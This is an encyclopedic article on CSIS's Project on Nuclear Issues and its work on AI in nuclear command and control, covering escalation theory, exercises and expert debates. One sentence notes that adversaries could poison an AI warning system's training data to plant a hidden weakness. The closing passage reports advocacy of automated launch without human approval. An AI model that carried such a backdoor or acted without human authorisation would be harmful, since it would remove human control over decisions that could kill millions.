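# The CSIS Project on Nuclear Issues (PONI) and its work on AI and nuclear risk

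## What the Project on Nuclear Issues is and what it does

The Project on Nuclear Issues (PONI) is a programme of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan, nonprofit think tank in Washington, DC. It trains early- and mid-career professionals who work in nuclear weapons policy, engineering and military operations. It holds conferences and public debates and publishes research, which CSIS's *Project on Nuclear Issues* page sorts into three areas: deterrence and escalation, risk reduction and arms control, and disarmament. Its longer studies include Project Atom, a series on US nuclear strategy. In recent years its speakers and authors have debated what AI should do in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and transmit orders to respond.

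CSIS launched PONI in 2003 because it worried that nuclear expertise was declining. After the Cold War, governments put less emphasis on nuclear weapons, and fewer young people learned about them. CSIS's *PONI 2014 Winter Conference* (2014), a booklet for participants, describes the shortage of expertise as "acute", especially among younger generations. By CSIS's count in that booklet, PONI had grown from a club of a few dozen people to more than 1,100 members.

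PONI belongs to the defence side of CSIS, which staff biographies call either the International Security Program or the Defense and Security Department. Clark Murdock was its director in December 2014. He had worked for the Air Force chief of staff and the House Armed Services Committee before joining CSIS in 2001. Rebecca Hersman, who argued that new technology could make a crisis jump suddenly to a much more dangerous level, was director in 2020. Heather Williams, an arms control specialist who came from King's College London and Harvard, was director in November 2026, according to CSIS's *About the Project on Nuclear Issues*. The handover dates are less clear. CSIS gives no starting date for Williams, and its staff list that month may have been out of date, since it still included a fellow for autumn 2025.

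CSIS takes no policy positions as an institution. Its reports carry a notice that the views in them belong to their authors alone, so a PONI paper's argument for or against a weapon is not the position of PONI or CSIS.

### The programmes

Most newcomers enter through the Nuclear Scholars Initiative. It takes graduate students and young professionals with less than seven years' experience, including a few who are not US citizens. They attend a two-day workshop in Washington each month from February to July, according to CSIS's *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* page. They question senior officials and technical experts, debate one another, and take part in simulations and tabletop exercises, in which they play decision-makers in an invented crisis.

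Andrew Fishberg was one of 25 scholars PONI picked for the programme in 2025. He was a doctoral student in robotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had earlier developed swarm robotics at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. CSIS's *Nuclear Scholars Initiative Class of 2025* lists the scholars' employers and studies. The class had six months of workshops and a writing requirement. Fishberg wrote about whether engineers can prove an AI system reliable enough for nuclear command and control. PONI sends drafts through peer review, mentoring by a mid-career specialist and a reading by a senior expert. Fishberg also thanks three other readers by name and discloses that he used ChatGPT to refine sentences.

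His paper came out that December as the first chapter of PONI's annual collection, *On the Horizon* (2025), by Ahmed, Badu and colleagues. The chapter is headed "Is AI 'Worth the Squeeze' for NC3?", but the contents page gives it a different title, about arms control. The book, edited by Doreen Horschig of PONI, is the eighth in the series and contains papers by 20 of the 25 scholars, arranged in six themed parts. Three of the first four chapters are about AI, and the book's other topics range from Kazakhstan's nuclear diplomacy to North Korea's command arrangements.

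An earlier collection, *Project on Nuclear Issues* (Conant, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2017), mixed scholars' papers with talks from PONI's conferences. Its eleven papers include one by an Air Force bomber pilot on the readiness of bomber crews and another on threats to nuclear command from space and cyberspace. Most contributors to both collections are at the start of their careers, and the reviewers for *On the Horizon* come from PONI's own circle of senior experts and mid-career members. The chapters in *On the Horizon* are therefore better evidence of what new specialists are thinking about than of what the field has settled. The written requirement for scholars has become lighter. For 2026, CSIS offers them the chance to publish a short analysis on PONI's blog, the Next Generation Nuclear Network.

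The Labs Nuclear Scholars Initiative, a shorter course for employees of the nuclear weapons laboratories, brings participants to Washington for a week, according to CSIS's *Programs* page. Of the 23 people listed in CSIS's *Labs Nuclear Scholars Initiative Class of 2025*, 21 worked at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore or Sandia, the three laboratories that design US warheads and their components. Many worked on particular weapons, such as the W87-1 warhead or the W88 carried on submarines.

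The Mid-Career Cadre is for more experienced people. CSIS's *Mid-Career Cadre* page lists a minimum of seven years in the field, though CSIS elsewhere gives the range as five to fifteen. Members serve for a year and meet every quarter, three times in Washington for one-day workshops called Deep Dives and once abroad. The July 2026 trip was to Britain and included a visit to the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds British warheads. Members also mentor the scholars and moderate conference panels, and they can write for the blog.

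At a Deep Dive, the cadre discusses a theme, such as alliances or the modernisation of nuclear forces, with people who have been in charge of work in that area. Recent guests have included directors of national laboratories and former heads of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces. CSIS has also described a larger version, in which 20 to 30 people from different backgrounds stay on after a regional conference to work out recommendations. The cadre's discussions are private, so outsiders can judge them only by what the members later write.

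PONI holds four conferences a year. The 2014–15 series followed the usual pattern, with three regional meetings and then a capstone conference in March 2015 at Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska, to which PONI invited back selected speakers from the regional meetings. At the two-day December meeting, 18 speakers, mostly students and young professionals, presented their research in six panels. Each panel had a moderator and a reviewer, usually senior figures from government, a laboratory or a university. Participants could also join a simulated crisis between NATO and Russia, and the secretary of the Air Force gave the dinner speech. Everything was off the record, which PONI's staff told participants would make the talk franker, so there is no public account of who objected to what.

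PONI has held live public debates on nuclear policy since 2009. Subjects in 2013 included Global Zero (the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons) and US policy toward North Korea. In January 2025 the subject was AI in nuclear command and control.

PONI also has training specifically for arms control. Under the name Developing the Next Generation of Arms Control Negotiators, CSIS has offered discussions and practice in the skills needed for treaty talks. It currently lists a cohort called Future Arms Control Experts, in which early- and mid-career people learn from former negotiators and inspectors. Negotiators learn much of what they know about bargaining and inspection from experience, so a long gap between treaties can prevent that knowledge from being passed on.

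### Money and participants

The US government pays for part of PONI's work. The 2017 collection had funding from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear warheads. CSIS's *Uniform Guidance Supplementary Financial Report* (2025) records $260,056 of spending on PONI under an Energy Department award in the year to September 2024. Another Energy Department award covered $326,290 for arms control training and a fellowship, which the accounts do not label as PONI's. Federal funding for PONI may be higher than these figures show, because the schedule that lists them leaves out $5.7 million in fixed-price federal grants to CSIS.

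Weapons manufacturers fund CSIS as a whole. CSIS's *Corporations* page lists General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX in its highest donor band, $250,000 and up. The *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* page lists the governments of the United States, Japan and South Korea, along with Taiwan, in the same band. Both lists cover fiscal year 2025, according to the *Our Donors* page. It is unclear how much of the corporate money reaches PONI. CSIS promises in its *Financial Information* to name the backers of specific projects on its publication and event pages. The 2025 *On the Horizon* credits only "general support to PONI", without naming a donor.

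Participants come from much the same institutions. Nine of the 25 scholars in 2025 worked for the US armed forces, the NNSA or a national laboratory, according to the employers CSIS lists. CSIS's *Nuclear Scholars Initiative Class of 2026* includes a planner at Strategic Command, an Air Force missile officer, a B-52 commander, an engineer on the Navy's new nuclear cruise missile, and employees of the contractors Leidos and TechSource who support the NNSA. It also includes doctoral students from MIT and the University of California, Los Angeles, a researcher from Brussels, and analysts from other Washington think tanks.

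PONI's close ties to the people who build, operate and pay for nuclear weapons could narrow the debate it wants to encourage, even without censorship. A young analyst who hopes to work at a laboratory or at Strategic Command has a reason to ask how to run the arsenal better rather than whether to keep it. Critics have raised similar concerns about think tanks in general and about CSIS. The news site Sludge, in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tank Warns of Weapons Shortage After Iran Strikes* (2026), drew attention to the arms industry's funding of CSIS as calls for more weapons production grew. A brief from the Quincy Institute, another Washington think tank, argues more broadly that donors' money leads to censorship and the filtering of viewpoints. Both criticisms concern funding and neither examines PONI's programmes, so it is unclear whether the same thing happens there.

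A fair amount of evidence counts against the worry. The first panel of the December 2014 conference included a lobbyist who worked to cut the number and cost of US nuclear weapons, as well as an instructor pilot on the B-2, a nuclear bomber. The Global Zero debate was about abolishing nuclear weapons. The 2025 scholars included researchers from the Federation of American Scientists and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and *On the Horizon* published "More Kill Vehicles, More Problems", a chapter on a new US missile interceptor. Even participants from inside the government can have unexpected backgrounds. One of the two employees whom the NNSA (2024) announced as new scholars had written a thesis on anti-nuclear activists in the Black Hills and planned a PONI paper that drew on the history of nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands.

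PONI lets opponents of current policy speak, which is evidence against the charge that it is one-sided. This is weaker evidence against the worry that PONI influences which questions its scholars pursue later. Settling that would require comparing their later work with that of similar people who trained elsewhere.

### Basic concepts

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Between nuclear powers, the threat depends on a secure second strike, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, for instance from submarines the enemy cannot find. Strategic stability means that rivals have little incentive to strike first. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, here towards nuclear use. A firebreak is a technical or political barrier that keeps a conventional war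 from becoming nuclear.

Leaders control nuclear forces through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry their orders. Fishberg, in the volume by Ahmed and colleagues, divides the work of NC3 into monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing forces and managing them. The American system has two layers. One handles everyday sensing and communications through satellites, radars and ordinary military networks. The other, the "thin line", is a smaller set of hardened links that must survive a nuclear attack and still connect the president to the forces.

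NC3 also has to meet the always/never requirement. The weapons must always work when a leader properly orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without authority. These demands are in tension because a lock that stops an unauthorised launch could also fail and block an authorised one.

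## How new technology could make a nuclear crisis escalate

*Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Hersman, Younis and colleagues, 2020) concludes that new sensors and software can help leaders manage a nuclear crisis but can also make it worse. A rival may notice that it is being watched and react, and leaders may misread what they learn. The report examines strategic situational awareness, which is the ability to see what is happening in a crisis, detect threats and tell real attacks from false alarms. It came out of two years of work by PONI and researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, who questioned an assumption strategists had held for most of the nuclear age, that war becomes less likely the more each side knows about the other in a crisis.

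### Three pathways to escalation

Hersman and colleagues call the first pathway provocation. It can begin when a state discovers it is under surveillance and cannot tell whether the purpose is defensive, or when the watching state sees a chance to strike first and does not want to miss it. In June 2019 Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a large uncrewed US surveillance aircraft. Iran said the aircraft had entered its airspace, which US officials disputed. The United States reportedly planned strikes on Iranian military sites, and the president called them off at the last minute. The danger would be greater against a nuclear-armed state. If North Korea believed that the United States could find and destroy its mobile missiles, it might treat any American drone overhead as a threat to them and feel pressure to use the missiles before it lost them.

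Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, sensors or command systems, so that one side can mistake an attack on one for an attack on the other. Until the mid-1980s the United States used its early-warning satellites only to detect nuclear missile launches. Its newer ones also direct missile defences and collect intelligence useful in a conventional war. Some Chinese experts have argued that in such a war China should consider acting against these satellites so that its conventional missiles can get through to regional targets. Washington might conclude that China was disabling its early warning before a nuclear attack.

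Information complexity means that leaders cannot find, manage or interpret the information they need. They may fail to decide in time or fall back on what they already believe. In one experiment that Hersman and colleagues cite, people doing simulated command tasks performed no better when they received more relevant information. They also said they understood the situation less well and trusted their teammates less.

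None of this evidence comes from a nuclear crisis. Iran had no nuclear weapons, the satellite example describes a hypothetical war, and the research on information overload mostly concerns consumers and experimental subjects rather than heads of government.

### How the study rated AI

Hersman and colleagues rated 28 technologies against eight risk factors. They call a technology intrusive if it has to enter a rival's territory, airspace or networks, and pre-emptive if it lets a state disrupt a rival's action before it is complete. A predictive technology lets a state anticipate a rival's action, and an action-enabling one gives a state new military options. The other four factors are whether a technology can damage a rival's systems, whether it depends on secrecy, whether a rival can easily disable it, and whether it serves both nuclear and conventional missions.

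A high-altitude drone is intrusive and vulnerable. The state it flies over can shoot it down, and its owner must then accept the loss or escalate. The team rates AI software that finds patterns in intelligence data as predictive and vulnerable. It might warn analysts that a rival was about to mobilise, which would give their leaders a reason to act before the opportunity passed. A rival that knew of the software might feel pressure to use its weapons early. The team counts such software as pre-emptive only if it also gives a state the means and incentive to stop the predicted action.

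AI can also add to information complexity. A leader who distrusts the software may dismiss a correct warning because it rests on signs that no human analyst would have looked for. A leader who is enthusiastic about AI may accept a false warning that nobody can check independently. Leaders also have to justify their decisions in public, which is hard when nobody can explain how the software reached its conclusion.

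These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and describe the AI of 2020. The team's example was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to analyse drone footage. An AI system that broke into a rival's networks would also be intrusive by the team's definitions.

### What players did in the exercises

The Project on Nuclear Issues ran eight tabletop exercises between February and October 2019, at venues including Lawrence Livermore and the Kings Bay submarine base. Nearly 150 people took part in total, ranging from former senior officials to PONI's nuclear scholars.

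Five of the exercises used a Taiwan scenario called "Blind Spot", set in 2024. After Chinese and Taiwanese naval vessels come dangerously close, China demands that Taiwan withdraw its ships from the strait. American ships nearby lose reliable satellite navigation, and several US satellites stop sending images. The other three exercises used "Risky Business", in which North Korea attacks a South Korean island, takes 50 marines hostage and then seizes a ridge 20 kilometres inside South Korea.

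In each exercise, a technology team proposed ways to collect information. A policy team, playing senior officials who advise the president, voted on each proposal.

| Proposal | Approvals, Taiwan scenario | Approvals, Korean scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| AI analysis software | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Cyber intrusion through an unknown software flaw | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
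| Drones | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Small sensors planted on land | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Policy teams were wary of anything that crossed a border. When they approved drones, they restricted where the drones could fly, usually keeping them out of the rival's airspace. They preferred underwater sensors to aircraft, partly because the public would be less likely to hear about a lost sensor and demand a response. They also favored less intrusive systems underwater. In the Taiwan scenario, players approved static nets of underwater drones at chokepoints all four times the option came up, but approved autonomous underwater vehicles with advanced sensors only a third of the time, even though these would have collected more useful information.

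This caution surprised the technology teams, who thought some of it was irrational. They wanted the best information, while the policy teams kept asking what each deployment would signal. After Iran shot down the Global Hawk, one group decided to send crewed aircraft into the contested area before drones because it feared a drone would be too tempting a target for China. Hersman and colleagues suspect that the recent news influenced that choice too much.

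Players approved the use of AI analysis in eight of nine votes. They required operators to test it before a crisis and have high confidence in it, and one condition was that allies should receive the results but not the methods. AI analysis may have met less resistance than drones because software that analyses data at home does not cross a border. The players thus judged proposals mainly by how provocative they were, although the greatest concern about AI in the study is how leaders interpret its output.

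Players could find no good way to separate a rival's nuclear command networks from its conventional ones, and they tended to reject spying on either. This caution left them ignorant of what the rival's leaders were deciding when they badly needed to know. They took more risks in the Korean scenario, where one participant said it would be "deeply irresponsible" not to learn as much as possible about North Korea's nuclear forces.

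PONI did not design the exercises to produce replicable, quantifiable data, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The published table and text do not match on the Korean votes about crewed aircraft and underwater vehicles. More importantly, no team played China or North Korea, so the exercises are evidence of what American players feared, not of whether those fears were justified.

### Wormhole escalation

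Rebecca Hersman took the argument further in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (July 2020). Herman Kahn, a Cold War nuclear strategist, had pictured conflict as a ladder with 44 rungs, rising from a low-level crisis to all-out nuclear war. Hersman objected that the ladder assumes states respond in proportion and share the same idea of deterrence. She proposed a different image, the wormhole, taken from physics and science fiction. In wormhole escalation, a conflict below open warfare jumps suddenly and unintentionally to the strategic level, where leaders consider nuclear weapons.

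Her first premise is that influence campaigns can have strategic effects. During the Cold War, many strategists accepted the "stability-instability paradox," the idea that because neither superpower could win a nuclear war, both felt free to fight smaller wars through proxies. The superpowers limited the risk partly by not attacking each other's central territory. Online campaigns now reach a rival's public directly. An adversary could leave the U.S. nuclear command system untouched and still persuade Americans that it or their president was unreliable. The president might then act hastily under public pressure, or be unable to act at all.

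Hersman's best-documented case supports only part of this. In 2018, attackers tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Britain, with a nerve agent. Researchers at King's College London counted 138 contradictory narratives about the attack in the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik over the following four weeks. The campaign spread doubt, but Western countries still expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats, and the crisis stayed far below the nuclear level. *Influence and Escalation*, a later report by Hersman, Brewer and colleagues, develops the premise through eight scenarios, four about Russia and four about China. The scenarios illustrate how a jump might happen, but they are not evidence that one has.

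The second premise is that shared sensors and dual-use weapons are eroding firebreaks. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Hypersonic missiles can evade older warning systems, so the United States may have to rely on conventional sensors for nuclear warning, which would make an attack on those sensors ambiguous. This is another case of entanglement, which can last for decades without causing a crisis. A wormhole is a sudden jump in escalation, and entanglement is one possible cause.

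Hersman's third premise is that regional nuclear powers can pull larger ones into a crisis. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan became openly nuclear-armed, they fought over Kargil in Kashmir. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, insisted on meeting President Clinton, and the United States helped to end the fighting. Hersman argues that governments may take greater risks if they expect such a rescue. Allies that count on American protection may do the same. Smaller nuclear states may also lack the territory to survive a first strike and retaliate, which gives them a reason to strike first. Kargil does show a great power being drawn in, but as a mediator, and the crisis subsided.

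AI contributes to the first two premises. It can produce deepfakes, which are realistic forgeries of sound or video. Hersman cites a fake image that appeared after American military vehicles collided in Lithuania during a NATO exercise. The image seemed to show that the vehicles had killed a child. AI can also identify people near sensitive military sites and tailor messages to them. Combined with better sensors and networks, it lets a military see more of an enemy's forces sooner, which gives the enemy a stronger reason to disable those systems.

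Much of Hersman's argument does not depend on AI. Russian broadcasters spread the Skripal stories, the United States began using its warning satellites for more than one mission decades ago, and how strongly regional conflicts draw in other countries depends on alliances and geography. AI could make a jump in escalation faster or more likely, but banning it would leave open most of the routes Hersman describes.

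### The India-Pakistan crises

Hersman's main example is the crisis between India and Pakistan in February 2019. A suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitaries in Kashmir, and India bombed what it said were terrorist bases at Balakot in Pakistan. Pakistan sent aircraft to bomb Indian-administered Kashmir, shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot. India claimed the pilot had shot down a Pakistani F-16 first. Two US defence officials said a count of Pakistan's F-16s had found none missing, but the dispute continued.

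False stories spread throughout the crisis. One WhatsApp rumour claimed that a leader of India's main opposition party had offered a bribe to the bomber's family. An election was approaching, and India's ruling party had 1.2 million volunteers working on its social media campaign. Facebook removed hundreds of fake accounts linked to Indian parties and Pakistan's military. Hersman argues that propaganda meant for domestic politics got out of control as the two countries neared a wider war.

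The crisis supports her claim that disinformation can make basic facts impossible to settle, but it gives less support to the idea of a sudden jump. A bombing led to an air strike, then a counterstrike and an air battle, and both sides stopped. This sequence fits Kahn's ladder well enough. Disinformation may even have helped them stop, since each government could tell its public that it had won. Hersman considers this possibility and calls such a peace "borrowed time". She expects rivals to compete harder over information in each new crisis, and the next collapse to be steeper.

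India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India fired missiles at sites in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two sides exchanged air, drone, missile and artillery attacks until a ceasefire on 10 May. India hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A deepfake circulated that appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets.

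All the conditions Hersman described were present: disinformation, entangled forces and outside powers. The fighting was also heavier than in 2019, as her "borrowed time" warning would suggest. Yet the attacks widened over several days and stopped short of nuclear use. Two crises cannot rule out a rare jump in escalation, but they count against any version of the thesis in which a jump is likely whenever those conditions combine.

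### Can the ladder be repaired?

The wormhole metaphor does not predict when a crisis will suddenly escalate. Someone who accepts the theory can say that a wormhole opened if the crisis escalates, or that none did if it stays limited. No crisis could prove the theory wrong unless the theory specifies the conditions for sudden escalation.

Some analysts would rather improve the ladder. *Reconstructing the Ladder*, a prize-winning student essay by Lo, Ng and Lo that does not discuss Hersman, argues that states build and remove rungs through geography, military capabilities, public statements and patterns of behaviour. After militants attacked India's parliament in 2001, India mobilised too slowly to retaliate. It then developed Cold Start, a doctrine of quick, limited strikes meant to avoid giving Pakistan a reason to use nuclear weapons. In 2011 Pakistan tested a short-range nuclear missile,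 the Nasr, which many analysts saw as an attempt to extend the nuclear threat to those limited strikes. Rivals can also add rungs by agreement. India and China have restricted firearms in border clashes since 1996, and their soldiers have fought with stones instead.

This kind of ladder can include disinformation, cyberattacks and much else that Kahn left out, but rivals also have to agree roughly on the order of the rungs. Lo and colleagues admit that they have not fully examined this, and that it is hard to say whether an attack on vital space infrastructure is more escalatory than a skirmish on land. Hersman's argument is most useful on this point. China might regard disabling a warning satellite as an ordinary act of conventional war, while the United States saw it as the start of a nuclear attack. Adding a rung for attacks on satellites would not help, because the two sides would put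 it in different places.

On this reading, a wormhole is a warning about where the escalation ladder fails rather than a forecast. Researchers could test it with an exercise in which one team disables a shared satellite for conventional military reasons and another team has to decide how to respond without knowing those reasons.

### Project Atom

PONI's strategy series still relies on the escalation ladder. The series began in 2015 with Murdock's *Project Atom*, a "blue-sky" review of US nuclear strategy for 2025 to 2050 that gave policymakers a range of options. CSIS revived the approach in 2023 to study how to deter two major rivals at once.

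For *Project Atom 2025* (Williams, Albertson and colleagues, 2025), PONI asked five experts to write competing strategies for managing escalation with China. They agree that deterrence is important but disagree about the role of nuclear weapons. Matthew Costlow and Kori Schake want nuclear weapons to play a larger role in the region. Mike Albertson wants military tools for every level of escalation, but he also argues that the two sides must create ways out of a crisis before it starts. Rebecca Shrimpton stresses alliances and continued attempts to talk to Beijing. Adam Mount warns that relying more on nuclear weapons would make American deterrence less credible and a crisis less stable.

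The editors, Williams, MacKenzie and Tiedens, mostly side with the first group and conclude that the United States may need to rely more on nuclear weapons and deploy more varied ones in the region. Northrop Grumman, which builds the B-21 nuclear bomber, funded the report and could profit from such a policy. The funding does not make the conclusion wrong, and the report also includes Mount's dissent.

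The editors say little about new technology in their introduction and do not mention AI. They cite research on wormholes and accept that cyber disinformation and the loss of firebreaks could open another path to nuclear use. Yet they write that China is "adding rungs to the escalation ladder", and they sort escalation by whether it moves towards nuclear use, spreads to new places or changes over time. Hersman worries about a crisis that moves too fast for leaders to control, while the editors give more attention to a long war in which the United States runs out of munitions. Their remedies include more factories, larger stockpiles and new regional nuclear weapons.

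Mount's proposal that governments publicly declare nuclear firebreaks and limits on their own forces addresses Hersman's problem more directly. Hersman thinks technical firebreaks have almost disappeared, so such political promises would matter more. But a promise to leave nuclear command systems alone works only if each side can tell which systems those are, and the players in PONI's exercises could not.

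## The case for and against AI in nuclear command and control

People who argue about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) often have different uses in mind. Engineers can use AI to design chips or predict when a part will fail. Analysts can use it to process images and radar signals, track missile launchers or predict an attack. Planners can use it in war games. AI could also recommend a response to an attack or, in the extreme case, authorise a launch. Depending on the use, an error could do anything from wasting a spare part to starting a nuclear war.

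NC3 also includes too many systems for a single answer on whether to use AI in it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many conventional networks and sensors feed information into them. AI in one of those conventional networks could influence a nuclear decision without being part of NC3.

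### PONI's debate in January 2025

On 24 January 2025 PONI held a public debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in NC3. Sarah Mineiro, who had worked at the Pentagon and ran the company Tanagra Enterprises, spoke in favour. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, spoke against. According to the transcript, CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), neither speaker represented PONI, and Mineiro told the audience that she was probably exaggerating a little for the sake of argument.

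Mineiro wanted AI across nearly all of NC3, but she would not let a machine authorise a launch. She argued that AI is already part of NC3, because missile-warning systems use it to process images and signals, and engineers use it to design chips. An intercontinental missile leaves about 25 to 30 minutes for a response. Software that quickly identified incoming objects and calculated their flight paths could give the president more of that time to think, though Mineiro did not estimate how much. She added that AI helps the military plan, run exercises and model how it would use its forces.

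Scharre replied that no AI system meets the always/never requirement. A system that is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time may be good enough to read X-rays, but not to help decide on nuclear war. There are also no data on nuclear war for AI to learn from. A system might therefore work well in peacetime, gain its operators' trust, and then fail in the first real crisis. Enemies could also fool it with false signals or plant corrupted examples in its training data to create a hidden weakness.

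Scharre had mentioned that in 2007 the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without noticing. In response, Chris Andrews, a member of PONI's Mid-Career Cadre, suggested that an automatic alert might have caught the mistake. Scharre agreed that simple checks could help, but he objected to systems so complex that their operators do not understand them. He said that self-driving cars improved through use on real roads and had accidents along the way, and that nuclear command cannot risk such accidents.

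On most individual jobs the two were closer than the motion suggested.

| Job | Mineiro | Scharre |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | For | For |
| Image and signal processing | For | Wary if the result feeds a nuclear decision |
| Tracking mobile launchers | For, as pattern recognition | For |
| Predicting a surprise attack | Did not address it directly | Against |
| Planning and war-gaming | For | Did not address it directly |
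| Recommending a response | Thought AI less suitable here | Against |
| Authorising launch | Against | Against |

Mineiro and Scharre still disagreed about using AI to analyze the information that reaches leaders in the minutes before a decision. Mineiro expected faster analysis to give leaders time to think. Scharre thought leaders would be more confused if they did not know whether to trust an algorithm, and that this confusion could use up the time they had gained. Mineiro was also more confident that the Pentagon could introduce AI responsibly.

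Her claim that AI is already in use depends partly on what counts as AI. She used the definition in US law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Fishberg, the MIT roboticist, points out in the volume by Ahmed and colleagues that this definition would include a spreadsheet fitting a straight line to data. It would also include the launch-detection systems of the early Cold War, but decades of experience with those systems are not evidence that a modern neural network, which learns its own rules from examples, would be equally safe.

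### Tracking launchers

Both speakers accepted using AI to track mobile missile launchers. But even reliable tracking is risky, because it could create the pressure to fire early that Hersman and colleagues feared with North Korea.

AI may protect retaliatory forces as well as threaten them. A year before the debate, Depp and Scharre wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient, if militaries used it properly. As armed forces adopted more AI, the website War on the Rocks asked them to revisit their arguments, which they did in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

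*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) lists machine miscalculation, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the dangers that researchers now study. More reliable AI would reduce miscalculation and accidents, but it would worsen the tracking problem because rivals fear accurate tracking.

### Petrov and false alarms

On 26 September 1983 a computer at a Soviet early-warning command post indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. Scharre argued in the debate that Petrov had context an AI system would lack. Petrov reasoned that a surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the warning satellites were new and might be faulty. He also understood that a mistake could kill millions of people.

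Philipp Rombach, formerly a researcher at Lawrence Livermore, thinks the Petrov story is a poor guide to AI. In his chapter of the volume by Ahmed and colleagues, he notes that Petrov had technical evidence too. The satellites' backup optical telescopes showed no missiles. Soviet leaders would also probably have waited 10 to 15 minutes for ground radars to confirm an attack. Rombach suggests that AI combining these sources might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov.

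This is plausible for the telescope, since software can compare two sensors. But it could have accounted for the satellites' rushed deployment only if someone had supplied that information. The incident also weakens Mineiro's argument about time. The Soviet Union had deployed the satellites to increase its warning from 15 minutes to 30. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds over Montana then set off the alarm, so a system meant to give leaders more time produced a false warning of an attack.

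An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows why false alarms are so hard to deal with. Suppose a warning system examines 1,000 ambiguous events a year and mistakes 0.1% of them for attacks. It will produce about one false alarm a year. Suppose also that a real attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and that the system would always detect it. The system then produces an average of 0.001 real alarms a year, so the share of alarms that are real is:

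0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 1) ≈ 0.1%

The system dismisses 99.9% of harmless events, yet about 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false. Even if false alarms were ten times rarer, only about 1% of alarms would be real.

Adding a second sensor helps much more. If it has the same error rate and its mistakes are independent, both sensors will misread the same event only once in a million times. About half of the alarms they agree on will then be real. Under this principle, which early-warning specialists call dual phenomenology, two different kinds of sensor must detect an attack before anyone treats it as confirmed. But if a single AI system interpreted the data from both sensors, one flaw could produce two false alarms.

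*The Unavoidable Technology*, by Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, argues that AI can strengthen nuclear stability. It is the main optimistic case from someone now at PONI, but it appeared online in March 2021, before Williams led the project. She taught at King's College London until 2022, according to the biography in Williams's *The Nuclear Order and Emerging Technologies*. Rombach draws on the article to argue that AI would probably reduce false alarms in modern warning networks and make operators less biased, while a person stayed in charge.

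In the calculation above, a tenfold improvement would cut false alarms from one a year to one a decade, a real gain in safety. Leaders would still need other evidence before they believed an alarm. Marion Messmer also sees a role for AI in early warning. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), she argues that it could help prevent escalation, but only if people understand the risks better.

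### Can engineers prove that AI is safe?

Testing alone cannot show that a system is safe enough if its failures are extremely rare. Fishberg illustrates this with self-driving cars. A human driver has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying in each hour on the road. To show that a car is 1,000 times safer, engineers would need about a billion hours of driving, because even then they would expect only one death. That is more than 110,000 years of continuous driving, and any change to the system would restart the count. Nuclear command has no comparable body of wartime experience.

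Fishberg's alternative is formal verification. Engineers build a mathematical model of a system, write down a precise requirement, and prove that the system always meets it within the model. Civil engineers similarly calculate whether a bridge can hold a hundred loaded trucks, rather than loading it until it collapses. He also proposes six levels of automation for NC3, based on a scale for self-driving cars.

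| Level | What the system does | Basis for trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends an alert when a signal crosses a set threshold | Long experience |
| 1 | Uses AI to find complex patterns in sensor data | Formal proof, if the model is sound |
| 2 | Summarises information for analysts | Explanations and human checks |
| 3 | Recommends actions using information from an operator | Explanations and human checks |
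| 4 | Gathers information and recommends actions, with human approval | Explanations and human checks |
| 5 | Launches without human approval | None that Fishberg considers sufficient |

Fishberg acknowledges that a proof is only as good as the model behind it. A proof based on the designers' assumptions would not have prevented Petrov's false alarm, for example, because they had not expected the reflection from the clouds that caused it.

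From Level 2 upwards, there is no precise requirement to prove, because nobody can state mathematically what makes an intelligence summary fair. Fishberg cites a theorem about systems that classify events as, say, attack or no attack. An imperfect system cannot have equal error rates of every kind for two populations if the events it detects are more common in one than in the other. For example, a warning system might miss attacks and raise false alarms at the same rates for two countries, but a larger share of its alarms about the more peaceful country would be false. The theorem does not show that AI would be more biased than human analysts, and Fishberg treats that question as unsettled.

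### Launch authority and the Dead Hand

Rombach finds only two prominent advocates of Level 5, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. They want an American "Dead Hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. They argue that new weapons leave too little time for a human decision. Rombach answers that automation could give people more time by helping them understand an attack sooner.

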